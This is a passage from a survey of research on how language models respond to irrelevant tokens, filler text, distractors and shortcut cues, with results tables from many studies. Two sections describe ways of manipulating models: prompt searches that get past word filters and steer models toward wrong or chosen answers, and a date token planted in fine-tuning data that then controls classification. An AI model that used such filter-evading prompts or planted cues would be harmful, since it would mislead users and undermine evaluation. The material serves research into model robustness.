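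| Share of ignore instructions | Average number of ignored pairs in between | Reads with at least 49 ignored pairs in between |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (training) | 4 | 1 in 56,000 |
| 98% (sparse test) | 49 | 37% |
| 10% (dense test) | 0.1 | Practically none |

The transformers could appear perfect on new strings with the same percentages as the training data, but they made scattered errors on both the sparse and the dense strings. The main model had six layers and 19 million parameters. Its error rate varied with the random seed and between checkpoints of a single training run. A one-layer LSTM made no errors in any of 100 runs, with only a twentieth as much training.

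The contrast probably comes from how the two architectures store the bit. An LSTM can learn to leave its state unchanged whenever it reads an ignore pair. If it does this exactly, a run of 1,000 ignored pairs is no harder than a run of one. A transformer has to find the right pair again at every read, and each ignored pair competes with it for attention. The errors on sparse strings are therefore consistent with attention dilution.

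Errors on dense strings are mostly failures to discard outdated writes. Dilution by ignored tokens cannot explain them, because the stored bit is usually in the pair just before the read. A dense string contains about 115 writes, and all but the last are out of date. The attention head must prefer the latest write to earlier ones that look identical apart from their position. *Exposing Attention Glitches* proves, for a simplified one-layer model, that even attention that puts all its weight on one token can choose the wrong write unless its weight matrices meet an exact condition.

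The same paper proves that a two-layer transformer can follow the rule, so the errors come from the weights that training produces. A penalty that makes attention more concentrated reduced the errors by about a factor of ten, but no method tested removed all of them. The researchers also wrote the task out in ordinary language, with worked examples, and gave it to general language models with around 10 billion parameters, which are now several generations old. These models could do the task but made rare errors, which became more likely as the strings grew longer.

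The experiment is closer to an irrelevant-token test than selective copying is, because it tests models with an amount of noise that was rare in training. Zuhri and colleagues later ran the task in *Tasklets* with 111-token strings, more than two values and the results of earlier reads hidden, but they tested each model on the same kind of strings it was trained on. They also averaged accuracy over individual reads and kept the 90% threshold, so a model that failed on one read in 20 would count as solving the task. *Exposing Attention Glitches* treats anything below 100% as a failure, on the grounds that small errors grow when a larger computation depends on the stored bit.

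### A noise token that the model also has to predict

To find out which parts of a transformer handle noise, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, trained a two-layer model on noisy in-context recall. Each sequence contains several copies of a trigger token q. The experimenters choose a target token at random for each sequence, and every q is followed either by this target or by a noise token that is the same in all sequences. If the target is B and the noise token is *, a sequence might look like this:

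… q B … q * … q B … q ?

The token after q is the noise token with probability α and the target with probability 1 − α. The same probabilities apply to the final token, which the model has to predict. During training, α was 0.5. The sequences were 256 characters long, with the remaining text generated from letter-pair frequencies in Shakespeare.

An earlier "q *" gives no evidence about the target, because noise follows q equally often whatever the target is. The second attention layer learned to ignore these pairs and attend to the places where the target followed q. A model trained first without noise and then with it learned the same pattern. Attention can therefore learn to skip a specific irrelevant token almost completely, even when it appears where the evidence would be.

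The full model still gave the noise token a probability of about 0.5, mainly because the second feedforward network had learned early in training that this token often follows q. When Chen and colleagues removed that network, the probability of the target rose to about 0.98.

The removal improves only the prediction of the target. During training, the noise token was the correct next token half the time, so a probability of 0.5 is right. On such data, a model that splits its probability evenly between the target and the noise token has an average loss of 0.69, while one that puts 0.98 on the target has an average loss of about 2 or more. The noise is irrelevant to identifying the target, but the model was also trained to predict the noise. The result therefore describes how a transformer divides two kinds of knowledge between its parts, and the full model's noise predictions are not a failure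 to ignore irrelevant text.

To explain the division, the researchers analysed the first training steps of a simpler model with one attention layer and one linear feedforward layer. They identified random variation in the gradients as a main reason the feedforward layer learns the fixed association while the attention layer learns to attend to the target.

They also looked for the same division in the pretrained Pythia models. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", Pythia-1B gave "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. They then replaced a weight matrix with a simpler approximation, which earlier work had found most useful in late feedforward layers, and the probabilities changed to 0.027 for "the" and 0.300 for "Spain". Here "the" serves as the noise token because it often follows "in" whatever the sentence is about. However, "the" is also a good continuation, and the prompt contained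 no added distractor.

### Random tokens as extra network layers

Trained models can show that a transformer learns to ignore some noise, but showing that it can never do so would take a proof. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (Nakada, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a random number of random tokens follows a prompt, the error stays above a fixed constant, however long and well designed the prompt is. This result is easy to read as a proof that a transformer can never learn to ignore such noise.

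The proof concerns one particular transformer with seven layers, which works as an interpreter. The prompt describes a second, "virtual" neural network, and the transformer runs that network on the input data. Every prompt token carries a vector and a number that assigns it to a virtual layer. The weight matrix of virtual layer ℓ is a sum over pairs of tokens with that number,

W_ℓ = Σ_k a_k b_kᵀ

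where a_k and b_k are the vectors of the two tokens in pair k. The transformer generates one token per virtual layer. To run a network with L layers, it generates L tokens, and the user reads the result from the last one.

Longer prompts can describe larger networks, which can approximate more complicated functions. For a function of p variables with β continuous derivatives, the error with a prompt of T tokens falls roughly as T^(−2β/p). With two variables and two derivatives, doubling the prompt length cuts the error to about a quarter.

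Nakada and colleagues then append K random tokens. K follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent random events, with a fixed average. The appended tokens receive layer numbers L + 1 and higher, and the user now reads the output after layer L + 1. In this setting,

max over f, min over prompts, of E[ max over x of |output(x) − f(x)| ] ≥ c

where f is the function to approximate, E is the average over the random tokens, and c is a positive constant that depends on neither T nor L.

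The reason is visible in the construction. If the first two random vectors are v_1 and v_2, the extra layer has the weight matrix v_1 v_2ᵀ. Let g be the correct output of the L layers that the prompt describes, and let relu set negative entries to zero. The transformer then returns

(v_2 · relu(g)) v_1

and the user takes the first entry as the answer. Since v_1 is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one, the answer is equally likely to be some number s or −s. If the target function is 1 everywhere, the average error is (|s − 1| + |−s − 1|) / 2, which is at least 1 for every s. A program that always returned 0 would do no worse.

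Part of the bound does not depend on random tokens. When the average of K is 1, K is 0 with a probability of 37%, and the extra layer then contains no tokens. By the same construction, its weight matrix is zero and the output is 0, so the error for this target function is again 1. This error comes entirely from reading the result one layer too late.

Reading the result one token earlier should remove the problem. When the transformer that supplies the lower bound computes layer L, it uses only prompt tokens with that layer number and gives all others a weight of exactly zero. It can do this because its attention weights do not come from a softmax and need not add up to 1. So the token generated for layer L is still g, whatever random tokens follow the prompt.

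The theorem takes its minimum over prompts for one fixed set of weights, so it does not show that transformers in general cannot ignore irrelevant tokens. Showing that would require a bound that holds for every transformer. The appended tokens are also not irrelevant in the sense of conditional independence, because the interpreter's rules make them part of the program. Appending them is more like adding a random line to the end of a computer program and running it. Dilution does not explain the bound either, since a fixed average of one or two tokens is enough to produce it.

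As evidence, the paper reports a test on GSM-IC, the arithmetic problems with an added irrelevant sentence. An instruction to ignore irrelevant content raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 80.5% to 84.5% and GPT-4o mini's from 91.5% to 93.0%. The scores are all multiples of half a point, so each may come from 200 problems, in which case the gains are eight problems and three problems. The test lends little support to the theorem, because the sentences in GSM-IC are meaningful and the benefit of a simple instruction suggests that models can ignore at least some of them.

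### Irrelevant text and uncertainty about the task

A second formal treatment judges added text by whether it makes the task clearer. Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Relationship between Prompts and Response Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, call it the prompt-response concept model. A model first infers from the prompt X what the user is asking about, the prompt concept Z_x. It maps this to a response concept Z_y, the content of a suitable reply, and then puts that content into words as the response Y:

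X → Z_x → Z_y → Y

The researchers measure uncertainty as entropy, H, which is zero when only one outcome is possible and 1 bit when two are equally likely. They show that

H(Y | X) ≤ H(Y | Z_y) + H(Z_y | Z_x) + H(Z_x | X)

The first term on the right covers the different ways to express the same content and any randomness in the task, such as a coin toss. The second covers inconsistency in the model's choice of content, and the third covers doubt about what the prompt means. Only the third term depends on the prompt. Adding information about the task to the prompt lowers this term, and a complete description brings it to zero.

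The main theorem goes further and states that the uncertainty of the response falls strictly as the prompt becomes more informative. One step of its proof sets H(Y | X) equal to the average of H(Y | Z_x), which is not true in general. If two concepts are equally likely and each leads to a different fixed answer, H(Y | X) is 1 bit, but the average is 0. The upper bound does not rely on this step. What holds without it is the standard identity

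H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, D) = I(Y; D | X)

where D is the added text and I is the mutual information, the amount that D reveals about Y once X is known. If the probabilities are those of a careful reader, the mutual information is zero exactly when D is irrelevant by the definition of conditional independence. Adding relevant text then lowers the average uncertainty, and adding a distractor leaves it unchanged.

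The theory assumes the language model has learned all three steps perfectly. Such a model would pass any irrelevant-token test. Extra tokens also could not raise its average uncertainty, because mutual information is never negative. The theory therefore describes the standard a model should meet but cannot explain why real models fall short of it.

Zhang, Verma and colleagues found that uncertainty did rise in practice. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo a prompt that told it to encourage a patient to do physical therapy after surgery. Into the middle of these instructions they inserted up to six or so sentences from SQuAD, on subjects such as the population of Florida and the national dish of Egypt. To measure uncertainty, they converted the responses to vectors with an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together, and calculated

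M = √(trace of the covariance matrix of the vectors)

M is small when the responses are alike and large when they differ. It was higher with the added sentences than without them, but it did not grow with every addition. The researchers suggest that the model treats the sentences as separate concepts alongside the original task.

The sentences are not perfectly irrelevant here, because they stood within the instructions, just before the reply's length limit. Even a careful reader might wonder whether the prompt's author meant them to influence the response. M also doesn't measure quality. More varied encouragement may be just as good, and consistent answers can be wrong. In another experiment by the same researchers, the small model Qwen2-1.5B gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in all 500 attempts.

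An earlier version of the paper also tested adding random letters before, after or within the physical-therapy prompt. M tended to rise with the amount of noise in all three cases. Letters within the prompt can break up its words and so remove information, but letters before or after it leave the instructions intact and contain no information about the task, so the theory's ideal model would respond exactly as before. In the same version, replacing some of the prompt's tokens with spaces or random tokens also increased M, but this removes part of the task, so it doesn't test irrelevant additions.

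## Meaningless tokens that improve answers

Irrelevant tokens can also make a model more accurate. Pseudo-words did so for gemini-3.1-fl on GPQA, and several experiments have added meaningless text specifically to improve answers. Such gains also violate invariance, because q(y | x, d) = q(y | x) rules out changes in either direction.

Meaningless tokens may improve a model's answers even if it doesn't treat them as evidence. Conditional independence describes an ideal reader who has already drawn every conclusion from the question, but a reader with limited time may do better after a silent pause. Extra tokens can give a transformer something like that pause, because it computes a vector for each of them in every layer.

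This possibility makes a drop in score harder to interpret. If a distractor disturbs a model enough to lower its score by 7 points, but the extra computation it allows raises the score by 5, the measured loss is only 2 points. If the same text were placed where it could not help, the measured loss would be the full 7 points.

### How blank positions can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out before it produces a token. Filler between the question and the answer adds positions without adding layers. Each added position can attend to the question and work on a different part of the problem at the same time, and the answer position can collect the results in later layers.

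Written reasoning is more powerful than filler tokens because each written token goes back in at the first layer, so a new step can start from a finished result. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* stresses this difference. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size. With a polynomial number of filler tokens, it can probably solve more of the problems in TC⁰, but none outside it.

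Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, demonstrated the effect with a task called 3SUM. The model has to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring tens. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 are both 10. A row of dots after the list allows a parallel solution:

1. In one layer, each dot's position attends to two items and adds them.
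2. In the next layer, it checks whether a third item cancels the sum.
3. The answer position checks whether any dot found a match.

On lists of 12 items, a small four-layer model reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66% without them, which is close to the accuracy of guessing on this data. But it learned to use the dots only when half of its training examples included the written-out sums of pairs. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models without dots.

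Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, found no benefit from these tokens for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. Large models at the time had not learned to use filler tokens from ordinary training.

### Filler in large models

By late 2025 this had changed. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer mathematics problems immediately, with no written reasoning. In one condition the numbers from 1 to N followed the problem, and in another the problem appeared several times. These are the accuracies on 600 generated arithmetic problems:

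| Model | Problem only | Plus counting to 100 | Problem stated ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 14.2% |

Repeated problems are not distractors, because they contain the task. Repetition also lets every word of the second copy attend to all of the first. The counting numbers are closer to distractors, but the prompt included the explanation that they were there "to give you extra space to process the problem", and this may have contributed to the gain.

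Opus 4.5's accuracy was between 55.5% and 58.7% at all four lengths tested, from 30 to 1,000, so a lucky choice of N cannot explain its result. On 907 competition problems, counting to 300 raised the model's accuracy from 45.2% to 51.0%, and the same amount of lorem ipsum filler text did equally well. Greenblatt chose the lengths in the table by testing Anthropic's models and used the same lengths for the others, so the gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro does not come from tuning the length on that model.

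Gemini 3 Pro's loss of 21 points is still unexplained. Greenblatt later tested the same model on questions that require recalling three facts in a row, and counting to 300 raised its accuracy from 18% to 34%. Filler can therefore help or harm the same model depending on the task.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines the internal workings of two open-weight models as the models use filler tokens. The tasks included questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?"

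| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One recalled fact plus a number | 54% → 72% | |
| Sum of two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Last letter or similar of a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences scored about 10 points lower on the first task. Filler before the question did not improve answers. The account of parallel computation predicts this, because tokens before the question cannot attend to it.

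On sums of two facts, more answers changed than the small net gain shows. With counting filler, 135 of DeepSeek's 1,500 answers went from wrong to right. If the net gain was about 3 percentage points, as it was with dots, about 90 answers must have gone from right to wrong.

When Brauer and colleagues converted the vectors at the filler positions into token probabilities, the first fact tended to appear at early positions, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts were usually present but the sum was missing. The answer position's attention to the question fell from a peak of 15.8% to 3–4% at the same layer. This fall need not cause the harm that attention dilution would predict, because the filler positions had already attended to the question and passed on its content.

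The researchers tested whether the answer depends on this content by transplanting it between questions. In 500 pairs of questions with the same added number but different facts, they replaced one question's stored keys and values at 100 dots with the other's. The other question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots therefore carried information specific to the question. This alone doesn't prove that the dots added computing capacity, since the model might only have moved a calculation there that it would otherwise do at the answer position. The gains in accuracy make added capacity more likely.

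### Slashes before the question

*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* reports that models solve more mathematics problems when a row of slashes is inserted between the system prompt and the problem. The models wrote out their solutions, and across six models accuracy rose by 0.3 to 2.6 points on MATH-500 and by 0.2 to 5.2 points on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems. Parallel computation cannot explain these gains, because the slashes come before the problem and so cannot attend to it. A few dozen extra positions would also add little to the hundreds of tokens in a written solution.

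The paper instead proposes a shift in the first layer. The slashes take some attention from the original tokens and have nearly identical value vectors, so each original token's attention output becomes approximately

new output = λ · old output + b

where λ is the share of attention left for the original tokens and b is the contribution of the slashes. The feedforward network then produces fewer values near zero and more large ones. Digits and operators have especially many values near zero, so the researchers suggest that the shift strengthens the tokens that matter most for calculation.

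The proof that b increases the spread of these values is doubtful. It assumes that b is random noise with a mean of zero, but the paper also describes b as a nearly uniform shift in one direction. A constant shift does not add variance in the way the proof requires.

As a test, the researchers left out the slashes and directly moved near-zero values further from zero. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 72.4% to 73.4%, compared with 75.0% with slashes. However, they used different settings for different benchmarks, so tuning may have contributed to the gain.

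The gains from slashes also depend on the number, type and position of the inserted tokens. In tests with 0 to 70 tokens, short rows helped by varying amounts and long ones caused a sharp drop. Fifty-five repetitions of "he" also helped, while random sentences did not. The researchers also compared slashes with question marks, trying several lengths of each and reporting the best. Question marks still lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 63.6% to 58.2%, while slashes raised it to 66.8%. Another test moved the tokens around the prompt. One model's score fell from a baseline of 72.4% to 69.6% with the tokens before the system prompt, and to 0% with them at the very end, where the model just continued the row.

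The paper doesn't mention using a separate set of problems to choose the length. Trying many lengths and keeping the best produces a gain even if none of them helps in general. Suppose each length changes the accuracy on a tenth of the questions by 40 points, up or down at random, and different lengths affect different questions. INS would be 4%, similar to gpt-4.1's on MMLU-Pro. The best of ten lengths would beat the baseline by an average of about 0.9 points on 500 questions and 3.6 points on 30 questions. Averaging repeated runs would not remove this gain, because the changes are real for those questions, but the gain would not carry over to new ones.

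Another concern is that the paper's baseline scores vary between tables. Without added tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 41.8%, 43.0% and 35.4% on MATH-500. This 7.6-point range is larger than any gain the paper reports for this model on the benchmark.

### Random documents and question answering

The best-known claim that noise helps comes from question answering with retrieved documents. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, gave models a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, the gold passage, and put random passages of 100 words before it:

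| Random passages | Llama 2 | MPT | Phi-2 | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 21.5% | 44.4% | 43.3% |
| 1 | 48.6% | 21.3% | 45.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 52.2% | 29.3% | 43.1% | 39.5% |
| 8 | 56.1% | 29.1% | 42.6% | 37.0% |
| 14 | 58.6% | | | |

Random passages did not always improve accuracy. Llama 2's accuracy was 8 points below its baseline with one random passage and 2 points above it with 14, while Falcon's accuracy only fell. When the gold passage (the one containing the answer) came first, far from the question, adding 14 random passages cut Llama 2's accuracy to 35.3%.

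In a more realistic experiment, a search system chose the passages. Adding 15 random passages to four retrieved ones raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, which is the paper's headline relative gain of 35%. Nonsense sentences made of random words also helped. Cuconasu and colleagues conjectured that a short prompt can make attention too concentrated and that noise spreads it out. When they added random passages, the entropy of the attention weights, which is higher when attention is more spread out, roughly tripled. They noted that this did not settle the question.

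*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the original results and found a simpler cause. The original setup asked for an answer of at most five tokens, allowed "NO-RES" as a way to decline, and cut off every response after 15 tokens. When the prompt contained only the gold passage, 73.6% of Llama 3's responses contained a placeholder, such as a row of underscores, instead of an answer. Adding random passages made these placeholders less common, which raised accuracy.

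The researchers then used each model's normal chat format, removed the option to decline and allowed 100 tokens:

| Model | Original prompt, gold only | With 14 random passages | Revised prompt, gold only | With 14 random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9% | 61.0% | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 | 14.6% | 67.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral | 75.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon3 | 71.3% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
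| Qwen2.5 | 59.6% | 52.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

Under the revised prompt, random passages lowered accuracy slightly in all five models. Under a second revised prompt, they still raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by 2 points. The five models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, but the larger models tested on NoisyBench also lost accuracy with random documents.

Amiraz and colleagues cite the original study for a milder claim, that random passages do no harm. Falcon's losses and the results with the gold passage first show that even this claim holds only for some models and placements.

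### Telling the explanations apart

The Power of Noise effect seems to come mostly from a badly handicapped baseline. For the other gains, the three candidate explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Tokens before the question | Tokens after the question | Length chosen on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | No gain | Gain | Gain remains |
| Shifted activations | Gain | Gain only through the answer's own tokens | Gain remains |
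| Lucky length or position | Gain at some lengths | Gain at some lengths | Gain disappears |

Extra computation fits the filler experiments well. Selection is a strong candidate for much of the gain from slashes, and a real shift in activations may account for some of it. A control that separates selection from the other two explanations is cheap:

1. Divide the questions at random into a tuning set and a test set.
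2. Try every length, position and kind of token on the tuning set, and choose one combination.
3. Compare that combination with no added tokens on the test set, using the same answer format and output limit.
4. Repeat with other random divisions and report the average gain.

The test set has to be large enough to detect a small gain. With the changes assumed in the slash example, the average over 250 test questions would have a standard error of 0.8 points even with unlimited answers per question, so a 2-point gain would be detectable. With 15 of the 30 AIME problems, the standard error would be 3.3 points.

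To test whether the chosen tokens help by adding computation or by shifting activations, a tester can put them after the question and block their attention to it. If the gain disappears, it probably depended on the tokens attending to the question, although an unfamiliar mask can also hurt performance by itself, as in the dispute over masked filler. In an ordinary distractor test, putting the distractor before the question avoids the benefit of extra computation without changing the model.

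## What passing or failing says about shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in familiar data but is not what the task asks the model to use. For example, if every positive film review in a training set happens to contain a date, a model can learn to look for the date instead of judging the review. An irrelevant-token test does not reliably show whether a model uses a shortcut, because the model may keep its answers after someone adds random tokens while still relying on a shortcut, or change them even though it relies on the right information.

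### Passing with a shortcut

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) gives an early example. It introduced PrOntoQA, a program that generates logic questions. A question lists some rules, such as "Every mammal is a vertebrate", adds that Sally is a cat, and asks whether it is true or false that Sally is a vertebrate. The intended solution goes from cat to mammal to vertebrate. In a first version of the questions, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, chose correctly between true and false almost every time, but it could have done so without following the rules. Exactly one sentence mentioned the property in the question, and it contained either "is a vertebrate" or "is not a vertebrate", so the model could get the answer by matching that string with the question.

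Adding pseudo-words before such a question leaves the matching sentence intact, so a model that only matches strings would still pass the test. Saparov and He instead added a sentence that contains the opposite string but is about an unrelated category, such as "Every insect is not a vertebrate." With both strings in the prompt, matching no longer gives the answer. InstructGPT still did well on questions with one or three reasoning steps, but its accuracy could fall to chance on questions with five steps when the rules came in reverse order.

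The added sentence may have left another shortcut available. In both of the paper's full examples with such a sentence, the unconnected category appears only once, while the category in the useful rule also appears in other rules. A program could therefore pick the sentence whose subject appears elsewhere, without following the rules. InstructGPT got both examples wrong in most of the printed answers, so it did not use this shortcut reliably.

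More generally, suppose that a model's answer depends only on a cue c(x) in the prompt. A distractor d can change the answer only if

c(x, d) ≠ c(x)

A model can pass either because it doesn't use a shortcut cue or because the distractors didn't change that cue. Pseudo-words, for example, can't add a date, a digit or an HTML tag.

Bayes' rule shows how little such a pass is worth. Suppose that a tester gives a 30% chance to a particular shortcut, and that 80% of models pass the random-token test whether they use the shortcut or not. After a pass, the chance is still 30%. Now suppose that the tester uses distractors that contain the cue, which only 10% of models with the shortcut would pass. After a pass, the chance falls to 5%:

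(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.05

After a failure it rises to 66%, because some models without the shortcut fail too.

Passing on randomly drawn text is also weak evidence of how a model will handle deliberately selected text. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts that avoid a task's vocabulary but still change how a model performs on it. A language model wrote 24 candidates about personas, rituals or styles, and a filter rejected any that contained forbidden words. The search kept the best five, had the language model rewrite them into 24 new ones, and repeated this for three rounds. On separate test questions from seven benchmarks, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% accuracy with the winning prompts, compared with 59.8% with an ordinary instruction to think step by step. For the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, the winning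 prompts did slightly worse than that instruction.

Part of the large gain may come from a weak baseline. With the ordinary instruction, Qwen3.5-27B solved only 33% of MATH-500, although it solved 74.5% of much harder Olympiad problems in the experiment with Shakespeare extracts. An output limit or disabled reasoning could explain the difference. If so, a prompt could raise the score simply by making the model answer more directly.

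Other searches found prompts that made models pick the first option, answer wrongly, or return even or prime numbers. These prompts usually worked better than a direct command such as "Always pick an even number". But Batorski and colleagues asked for prompts on themes of primacy to get the first option, and on themes of misdirection to get wrong answers. Such prompts hint at the desired behaviour, and they are instructions, so they are not strictly distractors. They do show that a prompt can pass a word filter and still steer a model.

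### Failing without a shortcut

A model can also change its answers without relying on a shortcut. Added tokens can dilute its attention, the prompt's layout can be unfamiliar, or small shifts in the logits can change the answer when two options score nearly the same. Pseudo-words, which contained no option letter to copy, still changed the answers to multiple-choice questions.

Badly written questions do not seem to be the cause either. Zhang and colleagues had three models flag ambiguous or underspecified questions among the 1,690 in their main experiment. The number of flags had almost no correlation with the size or direction of the change in accuracy.

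A shortcut may make a model more stable, because a model that picks an answer from one phrase has fewer steps to get wrong than one that works the answer out. Most of the new errors that pseudo-words caused on MMLU-Pro were wrong calculations, as one would expect if the pseudo-words disrupted the steps of working out an answer.

#### When a reasonable reader would change the answer

A failure may not always be a fault, because garbled text can be evidence that a document is unreliable, even if the text has nothing to do with the question.

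Suppose that a reader has to say when a bridge opened. From memory, the reader gives 1923 a probability of 80% and 1932 a probability of 20%. A document in the prompt gives 1932. In the reader's experience:

- 10% of documents are corrupted copies.
- Garbled strings appear in 50% of corrupted copies and 1% of intact ones.
- The date is right in 98% of intact copies and 60% of corrupted ones.

If the document contains garbled strings, Bayes' rule gives

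P(corrupted | garbled) = (0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.85

The chance that such a document has the right date is 0.15 × 0.98 + 0.85 × 0.60, or about 66%. For a document without garbled strings, the same calculation gives 96%. The reader then combines the document with memory, assuming for simplicity that no other date is possible:

P(1932 | clean document) = (0.20 × 0.96) / (0.20 × 0.96 + 0.80 × 0.04) = 0.86

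P(1932 | garbled document) = (0.20 × 0.66) / (0.20 × 0.66 + 0.80 × 0.34) = 0.33

The reader answers 1932 in the first case and 1923 in the second, which is correct given these assumptions. The strings are irrelevant to the tester, who knows that a program drew them independently of the document, but not to a reader who doesn't know this.

This objection is strongest when the answer depends on trusting text in the prompt, and much weaker when the model answers from memory or does arithmetic. A reader may doubt that the question is intact, but that is no reason to compute 22 / 2 + 9 as 19. If the reader is making this inference, we should also expect a garbled document to push answers towards what the reader already believed, but we would not expect pseudo-words to make many questions easier, or the affected questions to differ almost completely between models.

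A tester can check for this inference by stating in the prompt that a program generated and inserted the strings. The strings then no longer give the reader a reason to doubt the document, so the reader's probability for 1932 should return to 86%. If the strings still change a model's answers, doubt about the document is probably not the reason. The prompt without the strings needs a note of the same length, so that the presence of a note does not explain the difference.

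### Distractors that contain the cue

To expose a shortcut, a distractor has to contain the cue that the model may be using. Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, planted such a cue themselves. They fine-tuned models with LoRA, a cheap method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. In the training texts, a date appeared at a random place in texts of one class and never in the other. They then added a date to every test text, whatever its class:

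| Model | Texts classified as class 0 | Texts classified as class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Trained with the date in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Trained with the date in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

One date was enough to determine about 98% of the predictions. It made little difference whether the date came at the beginning, at the end or at a random place.

The accuracy loss also depended on the rank, or size, of the trained matrices. With one date per affected text, raising the rank from 1 to 64 increased the loss from about 4 points to 11. When injected tokens made up 10% of each affected text, the same increase in rank reduced the loss from about 2.5 points to 1.2. Sekhsaria and colleagues suggest that when the planted signal is strong, larger matrices let the model also learn from the rest of the text.

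The date has nothing to do with the meaning of the texts, but it predicts the class very well in the training data, so training rewards a model for using it. A pseudo-word test would not detect that the model relies on the date.

#### Sentence patterns

Some cues are part of the question, so no added text will reveal them. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied one such cue, the sequence of parts of speech. Their opening example is the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern as "Where is Paris located?" (adverb, verb, name, verb) and still got the answer "France".

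In a controlled experiment, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on pairs such as Paris and France, using a different sentence pattern for each subject domain. All the sentences expressed only a vague association between the two names, so the pattern was the main clue to the domain. These are the accuracies of the 13-billion-parameter model:

| Wording | Domain's own pattern | Another domain's pattern |
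|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

The model did equally well with synonyms and antonyms, so the meaning of the connecting words hardly mattered. Memorising the pairs cannot explain the whole result, because the pairs stayed the same when accuracy fell from 94% to 40%. But the model usually failed when the wording was nonsense, so the Paris example is not typical of how these fine-tuned models behaved.

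Unlike in the usual test, an unchanged answer here is a warning sign. If someone changes "located" to "undefined", a careful reader should no longer give the original answer with the same confidence.

#### An unrelated person's pronoun

*Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports a cue that nobody had planted. Five open models had to fill in "she" or "he" in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." In some prompts, an earlier sentence mentioned "her car" or "his car", meaning the customer's. The customer's gender gives no information about the mechanic's.

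The models nevertheless tended to repeat the gender of the earlier pronoun. In most models, that gender became the best predictor of the answer, while the correlation with occupational stereotypes weakened or disappeared. Unrelated sentences without pronouns generally changed the answers much less, except for Llama 3.1 8B in one comparison. The comparison between "her" and "his" is cleaner because those two prompts are otherwise identical, whereas the unrelated sentences also differed in subject and wording.

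Copying explains some of this effect. In ordinary text, two nearby pronouns often refer to the same person, so repeating the last one is often right. But Kumar and colleagues found that a uniform tendency to repeat could not account for the answers in 19% to 52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model. This share also depended on the order of the two options. For gpt-oss-20b, it was over a quarter in one order and 3% in the other.

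#### Removing the information that matters

A tester can also remove text that the task requires. If the model still answers correctly, it must be getting the answer some other way. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* with CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect.

Removing the background conditions and the description of what causes what lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When Clarke and colleagues then removed the probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance across three versions of the test. Common sense may have helped with questions about everyday events, but the question generator also left patterns that models could use. For many questions, comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contained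 "increase" or "decrease" was enough to find the answer. A simple classifier trained on surface features reached 87% accuracy.

Clarke and colleagues also deleted single tokens. In one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" took gpt-5.2 from 100% correct to about 0%. In a nearly identical question, the model began at 8% correct, and several deletions raised it to almost 100%. They read this brittleness as a sign that the model relies on superficial patterns. The brittleness is weaker evidence than results from removing necessary information, since pseudo-words also change answers in both directions while leaving the question intact.

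### A two-by-two design

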